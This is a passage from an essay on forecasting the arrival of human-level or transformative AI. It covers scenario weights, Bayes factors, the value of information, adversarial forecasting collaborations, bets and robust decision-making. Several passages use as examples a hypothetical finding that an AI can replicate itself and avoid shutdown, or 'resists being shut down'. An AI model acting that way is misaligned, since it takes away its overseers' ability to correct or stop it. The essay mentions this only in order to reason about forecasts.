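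With the table's estimates, she can't put the chance of human-level AI within five years above 70%, even if she is certain that the trend will continue. To say 95%, she would have to believe both that the trend will continue and that it leads to human-level AI on schedule. She can't go below 5% either, unless she also thinks that a new idea could not arrive and spread within five years. Even to go below 10%, she would have to give the trend less than an 8% chance of continuing. Gott's rule, which uses only the trend's age, gives it a 58% chance of lasting five more years.

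Her weakest figure may be the 20% chance of a new idea within twenty years. It could be too low, because language models went from a minor research topic to a huge industry in less than a decade, and the next idea would benefit from the chips and software that companies have built for them. It could also be too high, because nobody has the idea yet and more than one may be missing. An error here would have a limited effect, since she gives that scenario only a quarter of the weight. Raising the 20% to 50% increases the overall chance within twenty years from 69% to 77%.

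She can also use the scenarios to update her forecast as time passes. If five years pass without human-level AI, the weight on the continuing trend falls from 40% to 18%, because early arrival was likely in that scenario. The weight on the slowing trend rises to 45% and the weight on the need for a new idea to 36%, and the chance of arrival in the following fifteen years is 53%. In practice she will learn more than this, because she can watch the trend itself. If AIs keep improving at the old rate for five years and still can't do human-level work, she should conclude that the trend doesn't lead there as quickly as she assumed, and use a figure lower than 70% in her next forecast of this kind.

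The method does not cover scenarios she has not thought of, such as a war that destroys most of the world's chip factories, but she can add a row for "something else" with a modest weight and a wide range of figures. She also must not invent six scenarios in which the technology arrives early and one in which it arrives late, then treat all seven as equally likely. If she splits a scenario in two, she should divide its weight between them.

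### When confidence is justified

Physical laws can justify near-certainty. Carlini points out that nobody can reach the Moon by building taller towers or better hot-air balloons, and physics explains why. But the law has to rule out the goal as well as the method. Engineers knew that they couldn't fit a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but anyone who concluded from this that computers would always fill a room was wrong, because transistors replaced the tubes. Rutherford's argument about protons also ruled out only a method.

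Carlini knows of no comparable law for language models. People have proposed many limits, but he regards these as assumptions about how the models work. Around 2021 he was himself fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. He now advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down an exact task they think AI will never do, and to change their mind if an AI does it.

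Carlini still suspects that something will stop language models from improving exponentially, but admits he can't say what. In March 2025 he would not have been surprised if, within three to five years, they either outperformed experts at most cognitive work or improved only in ordinary ways. He considered something in between more likely than either. He mentioned GPT-4.5, an expensive OpenAI model that was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests, as a possible sign of a plateau. METR's longest measured time horizon then rose more than tenfold in roughly a year. A forecaster who had treated GPT-4.5 as proof of a plateau would soon have been wrong, while one with Carlini's wide range only had to adjust the probabilities within it.

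A forecast of the near future can be much narrower than a long-range one. In the earlier example of a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, Farmer and Lafond's simple formula gives a range of 66% to 125% of today's cost for next year, and 11% to 124% for ten years from now. Many things also can't happen quickly, whatever anyone decides. A chip factory takes years to build, so a forecaster can be very confident about how many will be running next year and much less confident about the number in 2040.

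Forecasters can be confident about a more distant future when they understand the mechanism that produces it. Demographers, for example, can forecast the number of 30-year-olds in ten years by counting today's 20-year-olds. They can't do this for 2070, because the people who will be 30 then haven't been born yet. Someone forecasting AI can reason the same way about the electricity supply of data centres already under construction, but not about discoveries that researchers have yet to make.

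Someone can be very unsure when a technology will arrive and still be fairly confident that it will or won't arrive within certain periods. Ord's distribution, which is among the broadest, implies about a 90% chance that transformative AI will not arrive within three years and about a 90% chance that it will arrive within a century. He puts the chance within five years at about one in five. Answering "fifty-fifty" for all three periods would imply that transformative AI has no chance of arriving between three and 100 years from now.

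## Deciding whether a debate is worth having, and what to do if it is not

People who hold forecasts as wide as Ord's still argue about them, sometimes for years. That time could go into gathering evidence or preparing, so it is worth asking beforehand whether the argument could achieve anything. Four questions, asked in this order, are usually enough:

1. Are both sides answering the same question?
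2. Do their probability distributions differ much?
3. Do they expect different observations before the decision is due?
4. Would either answer change what anyone does?

### Are both sides answering the same question?

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, took up the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with the motion, later analysed how the two sides had talked past each other. By his account they kept moving between several questions:

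- Could AI destroy humanity if nobody worked to prevent it?
- Will it do so, given the work that people will in fact do?
- When could AI become that capable, and will language models get it there?
- What should governments do about it?
- Does this danger deserve attention alongside AI's present harms, such as misinformation?

Byrnes explains the difference between the first two with an analogy to city fires. An outsider can truthfully say that fires rarely spread through a city, but spreading fires are rare partly because of the work of a fire chief who thinks about them all the time. LeCun said there was no existential risk because researchers would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the risk to solve it, which is compatible with LeCun's claim.

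The motion didn't mention a date. If astronomers found a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, people would still call it an existential threat. The debaters argued about timing anyway, even though only Mitchell disagreed with the others about dates. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, and his opponents gave the same range for superhuman AI. Byrnes disagrees with LeCun mainly about whether LeCun's proposed design for a human-level AI would obey people. Engineers can make progress on that technical question without agreeing on a year.

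In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a way to detect verbal disputes, in which people disagree only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. Suppose one person says that AGI will exist by 2030 and another says it won't. They could instead estimate the chance that machines will be able to do 99% of today's remote jobs by then. If both say 30%, they were disagreeing about what "AGI" means, which matters only if something depends on the definition, such as a contract with a clause about AGI. If one says 60% and the other says 10%, they have a real disagreement, and the question about jobs is a better way to debate it.

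Some of the disagreements that remain are not about the future. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk in Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This is useful because each kind calls for a different response. People can agree on a definition, look up a fact and test a causal claim, but no forecast will settle a disagreement between someone who would accept a 1% risk of extinction for faster growth and someone who would accept none.

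### Do the distributions differ much?

Here are two invented forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, both made in 2026.

| | By 2031 | 2031 to 2046 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Ben | 15% | 40% | 45% |

If Ana and Ben each spread their middle figure evenly over its fifteen years, Ana's median is 2037 and Ben's is 2044, so on a panel they would seem to be an enthusiast and a sceptic. But their forecasts overlap by 80%, which is the sum of the smaller figure in each column (15 + 35 + 30). Suppose a judge who considers them equally likely to be right learns in which period the AI arrived, and picks whoever gave that period the higher probability. The judge will pick the right forecaster only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. An evening of argument is unlikely to show which forecast is right when even knowing the period of arrival would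 barely help.

Ord thinks that much of the debate about AI timelines is of this kind. Some people stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter so much, while others stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true of his own probability distribution.

Two groups can agree on one forecast and be centuries apart on another. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant saw an 88% chance. Debating that question would have been a waste of time. But the groups disagreed about when AI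 would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group gave a median of 2045, and the sceptics gave 2450.

### Do they expect different observations in time?

A gap of four centuries is worth discussing, but discussion goes better when something observable depends on which view is right. The Bayes factor measures how much an observation would help. It is how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under the other, and an onlooker multiplies her odds on the first view against the second by this number.

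Suppose a reader starts at even odds between two views of AI. Supporters of the first view give a certain test result a 60% chance of appearing this year, and supporters of the second give it 50%. If the result appears, the Bayes factor is 60/50 = 1.2, and her belief in the first view rises from 50% to 55%. If the two sides had said 80% and 20%, the factor would have been 4 and her belief would have risen to 80%. It would take about eight independent results of the weaker kind, all favoring the same view, to shift her belief as much as one of the stronger kind.

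Rosenberg and colleagues published both groups' median probabilities for dozens of events by 2030, so we can do the same calculation with real forecasts. We treat each group's median as its prediction. The last two columns show the probability that an onlooker who starts at 50% should give the worried group's view once an event's outcome is known.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
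|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that an AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |
| Government requires tests before an AI's release | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% |

If METR found that an AI can replicate and avoid shutdown, that would almost settle the matter. But the onlooker has to put the chance of this finding at only 13%, the average of the two groups' figures. Most likely she will wait until 2030 and her belief will have fallen only from 50% to 43%.

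She would learn more from the row about required testing, whichever way it turns out, but only about which group understands governments better. The median member of each group said that required testing would not change their estimate of the danger from AI. A good test of a disagreement therefore needs an event to which the two sides assign different probabilities and that also bears on what they disagree about. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, leaves open how much a group's being right about 2030 should increase anyone's trust in its forecast for 2100.

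The observation also has to come before the decision. A minister who has to decide in 2027 cannot use a result due in 2030.

### Would either answer change what anyone does?

Suppose that preparing for a disaster costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100. Preparing is worth it for anyone who thinks the disaster has more than a 10% chance. If one official says 20% and another says 60%, both should prepare, so they don't need to settle their dispute to make this decision.

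An official who sees a 3% chance of losing 100 and one who sees a 20% chance do have reason to debate, because they disagree about whether to spend 10 on preparation. The first expects to lose 3 by doing nothing, while the second expects to lose 20. Their minister thinks each is equally likely to be right, so her own estimate is 11.5% and she prepares. If she could first find out who was right, she would spend 10 half of the time and accept an expected loss of 3 the other half, an average of 6.5. Finding out would save her 3.5 on average, so she should pay for an inquiry that would give her the answer for less than that.

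This figure is the value of information, and it depends on the decision as much as on the forecasts. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were much too high. That is right about cheap precautions. A measure that removes a danger is worth taking if its cost, as a share of the loss, is smaller than the probability of the loss. People who estimate the probability at 1% and 25% should therefore both support a measure that costs a thousandth of the loss, but they should disagree about one that costs a tenth. They don't need to settle the probability to discuss safety tests, but they may need to return to it if someone proposes halting AI research for decades.

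### What happened when forecasters argued

Even a debate about a real and important disagreement may not bring people closer together. The organisers of the institute's 2022 tournament hoped that experts and superforecasters would converge, but in most risk categories they didn't, as Scott Alexander (2023) recounts in *The Extinction Tournament*. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

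Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody was going to prove them wrong about 2100. They point out that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. Making extreme forecasts only for the long run is weak evidence of bias, because somebody who expects the danger to come late would do the same. Overestimating how worried others are is harder to explain without bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that neither group had a better overall record for the other to defer to.

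Alexander had a simpler explanation. Many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before, and a few months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, may not have been enough to absorb them. The 2023 project tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks, the 22 participants read, wrote and met in pairs on video calls, many of them with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse that would keep the human population tiny or desperately poor for a million years.

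| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave events outside the project as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking the risk more seriously than the three had expected. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the others held firm, because in a survey afterwards each group could summarise the other group's arguments much as that group would have put them.

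The wording of the question explains some of the gap. When the institute asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for the original question. When the question covered the next thousand years and counted very low well-being or a halving of the population as well as extinction, the groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

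The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts and a few more for longer study. The best question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If a group did find this, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, and the median worried participant's would be 25%.

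Arithmetic explains part of this. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold them. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think she has more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. In some cases, answering a single question can still close a large gap between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree mainly about whether that growth will come, so they will nearly agree once they know. The project found no question that would bring people so close to agreement.

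The two groups would also learn most by 2030 from different people changing their minds: respected researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AIs pursue the goals people intend) for the worried participants, and superforecasters for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important news, though simple deference could also explain it. In either case, a campaigner who wants to persuade sceptics might do better to spend a long time with one superforecaster than to debate many strangers.

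The sceptics and the worried group plainly started from different prior beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. Rational people with different priors can still disagree after learning each other's probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must have the same probability if they start with the same priors and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that it is doubtful whether people have identical priors in practice.

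The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this may come from the position rather than the people who hold it, because predicting a break with precedent requires more explanation. Another reader replied that this doesn't make the long arguments any more reliable.

The 22 participants were too few, and too carefully chosen for their disagreement, to show that argument never changes minds. Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more shifts in belief. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had changed a little. These results are self-reported, and the scientists could run experiments to test their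 disagreements, which isn't possible for claims about the year 2100.

### Disagreements that no experiment can settle

Fisher and Severini think the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about the philosophy of history. Their best example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that each individual technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but holds that new technologies keep taking over from old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. If language models stopped improving tomorrow, neither Kurzweil nor a sceptic would have to change their view, because Kurzweil could say that the next technology was on its way and the sceptic could say that the boom was over.

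In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups agreed that very capable AI would come, but disagreed about how fast the world changes and which past events are a guide to the future. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, even though theoretical arguments had not. So measuring the right thing still matters, even to people whose starting points are philosophical.

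In 2004 the mathematician Mike Alder proposed the rule that what experiment cannot settle is not worth debating. By that rule, the two groups should not debate at all. The rule is useful against arguments about whether a machine "really" understands, where both sides expect the machine to behave in the same way. Alder himself admitted that it also excludes a great deal that is not nonsense.

If people debated only questions that evidence could settle, they would neglect decisions that have to be made before the evidence arrives. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien ships approaching. Nobody has a tested model of what alien fleets do, and no experiment could supply one, but people would be foolish to wait until the ships landed to discuss them. An argument can also change a forecast without any experiment by exposing a mistake, such as multiplying ten linked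 probabilities as if they were independent.

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in the inevitability of transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. If so, a dispute about the philosophy of history affects how companies and governments behave now. A sceptic who persuaded a few of their leaders could reduce that pressure, so the debate may be worth having even if no experiment could ever prove her right.

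Alder's rule also allows debates that aren't worth having. An experiment could settle many questions nobody needs answered, such as whether an AI will pass a certain test in March or in May. The officials whose estimates were 20% and 60% could find out who was right by waiting for many similar cases, but they would have prepared in every case anyway. It is better to ask whether the debate could change a decision, whether or not an experiment could settle it.

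### Should people stop arguing about dates?

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AIs. She thinks people have known for years that the risk is too high and too close, and that they should spend their time on solutions. She thinks a pause is worth demanding whether the danger is three years away or fifteen, so most new forecasts make no difference to her. She argues that a strategy is too fragile if every new AI model makes someone change it. She has seen people drop promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker, worse ones, as if work finished after the median forecast date had no value. She also thinks that talk of timelines frightens newcomers without giving them anything to do.

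One reader agreed that people focus too much on the median, but said that forecasts with some empirical basis had already drawn the attention of officials who would otherwise be busy with other problems. Many of the people with the most power to act don't yet believe that very capable AI could arrive within a decade, or haven't taken it in. Elmore answered that dates cause panic and quibbling, and that officials will listen once the public is worried.

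Elmore is right about her own decision, because the action she has picked makes sense at almost any date. Arguing about the date can't help her choose it, but it could help a student deciding whether to spend six years on a doctorate. The reply to Elmore is about persuasion. An official may start to pay attention because serious people say "possibly within five years", but those people can say that without spending months arguing over whether the median is 2031 or 2034. Neither side measures how forecasts affect officials, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

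Using dates to get attention also carries a risk. Ord expects some people to dismiss the warnings about AI if 2027 passes quietly, because so many newspapers reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is less precise than naming a year, but it will still be a fair statement in 2028.

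### Bets and agreed observations

Two people who still disagree after a fair discussion can bet. Suppose one gives an event a 60% chance and the other 20%. If a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens is priced at 40 cents, the first expects to gain 20 cents by buying it and the second expects to gain 20 cents by selling it. If they had said 55% and 50%, each would expect to gain only two and a half cents at the midpoint price, which suggests they had little to argue about. Betting also requires them to write a question that somebody else can settle, and it lets them end the conversation without either giving in.

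Bets work badly for the largest questions, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The sceptic can pay the pessimist now and be repaid a larger sum later if humanity survives, but the terms then depend on interest rates and on whether the pessimist will pay. Few people will tie up enough money for twenty years to make the bet meaningful.

They can also agree on an observation to wait for, and write down now what they will believe afterwards. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to some disaster and a 25% chance to a warning sign appearing by the end of 2027. If she says the sign would raise her estimate to 30%, its absence has to lower her estimate to 16.7%, because the two must average out to the 20% she holds today:

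0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 16.7% = 20%

People often say what would make them more worried about a technology but forget to say what would make them less worried. Writing that down makes it harder to dismiss an uneventful year as uninformative.

The two sides also need to describe the observation in detail. An adviser to the 2023 project suggested that people can read the same words and picture different events. If both sides are asked to imagine an AI that "resists being shut down", a worried person may picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory result that only technically meets the definition. When such an event occurred, they would immediately disagree about what had happened.

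### Choosing a plan that works at many dates

If nobody can settle the forecast in time, people may still be able to agree on what to do. Analysts usually settle on probabilities first and then rank the options. Robust decision-making, the RAND researchers' method for deep uncertainty, starts from the options and works out what someone would have to believe for each to be a mistake. It goes roughly like this:

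1. List the possible plans, what would count as success, and the unknowns that could affect it.
2. Calculate how each plan turns out under many combinations of the unknowns. In a large study, a computer runs a simulation thousands of times.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which a plan does badly, and describe them simply.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a trigger for revising it later, and calculate again.
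5. Show the people who have to decide what trade-offs remain, and which beliefs would favour each plan.

In an invented example, a government is preparing for AI that can do most office work. The table gives the total cost, in billions, of three plans for each of Ana and Ben's three periods.

| Plan | Arrival by 2031 | 2031 to 2046 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until it is obvious | 100 | 40 | 0 |
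| Full programme now | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Small programme now, expanded if an agreed indicator moves | 35 | 20 | 5 |

A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the same period. The largest regret is 80 for waiting, 30 for the full programme and 15 for the small programme. The small programme is the best plan in only one of the three periods, but its cost is always within 15 of the best plan's.

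Ana and Ben can both support the small programme because it has the lowest expected cost under either person's probabilities. With Ana's, it has an expected cost of 20.75, compared with 24.75 for the full programme and 49 for waiting. With Ben's, it has an expected cost of 15.5, compared with 26.5 for the full programme and 31 for waiting. Someone should prefer the full programme only if she gives arrival by 2031 more than a 50% chance, and should prefer to wait only if she gives "later or never" more than about 89%, assuming in each case that she splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two periods. Few people who have thought about AI hold probabilities outside those limits, so most of them don't need to settle the date before they act.

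The small programme's weakness is its reliance on the indicator. If AI improves so suddenly that the indicator gives no warning, an early arrival might cost 90 instead of 35. Ana's expected cost would then rise to 40 and she should switch to the full programme, while Ben's would rise only to 23.75 and he should stay with the small one. In that case their disagreement about dates would matter. Before they argue about it again, they could find out how reliable the indicator is, or start the slowest parts of the full programme now.

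The method still requires analysts to judge probabilities. An analyst who leaves out an alien invasion, for example, has judged it too unlikely to include, and adding a far-fetched scenario can change which plan has the smallest regret. The method also needs a good range of options. If the government could only wait or build the full programme, there might be no plan that both sides could accept.

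### Ord's two warnings

Ord warns planners against using uncertainty as a reason to pick whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Similarly, a minister who hears that transformative AI may come in 3 years or in 100 has to plan for both.

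The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. It probably won't until the AI is nearly here, and by then only hasty and blunt measures will be left. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, argues against waiting with the example of Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, but his warning was still valuable. His example shows that a missing date alone is a poor reason to do nothing. The essay also says that smarter-than-human AI is known to be lethally dangerous. Many of the sceptics above would dispute that, and not knowing the date doesn't help decide who is right.

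Taking late arrival seriously also changes what is worth doing. By 2035 the United States will be in its third presidential term from now, other companies may lead the field, and public opinion about AI may have hardened. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans that fit today's companies and politicians, and to say fewer things that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens soon. He also defends slow projects, such as founding an organisation, training students or writing a book. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Elmore is therefore right to complain about people who abandon good projects over small shifts in the median forecast.

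### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

Ord accepts that people should prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would suggest, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks governments prepare far too little, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much, betting on an early date instead of just insuring against it.

One reader of his essay thinks most people working to reduce the dangers of AI should act on the assumption that it will arrive early. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and it is easier to design measures for a world that still looks like today's. Early arrival is also more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. The reader argues that work aimed at the next few years will often be useful later too, while long-term work tends to be worth little if AI comes early.

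Whether that is enough depends on the probabilities. In the simplest case, short-term work helps only if AI arrives within five years, and long-term work helps only if it arrives later. At Ord's figure of one in five, short-term work comes out ahead only if it does more than four times as much good when it helps as long-term work does when it helps. If short-term work also achieves half as much as long-term work when AI comes late, it breaks even by doing twice as much good when AI comes early as long-term work does when AI comes late. The reader gives a 50% chance to a different event, that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. Using 50% in the simplest case, short-term work comes out ahead if it does any more good when it helps than long-term work does. Ord and the reader's disagreement about dates therefore affects how people should spend their careers, unlike the disagreement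 between the officials, who would both have prepared anyway.
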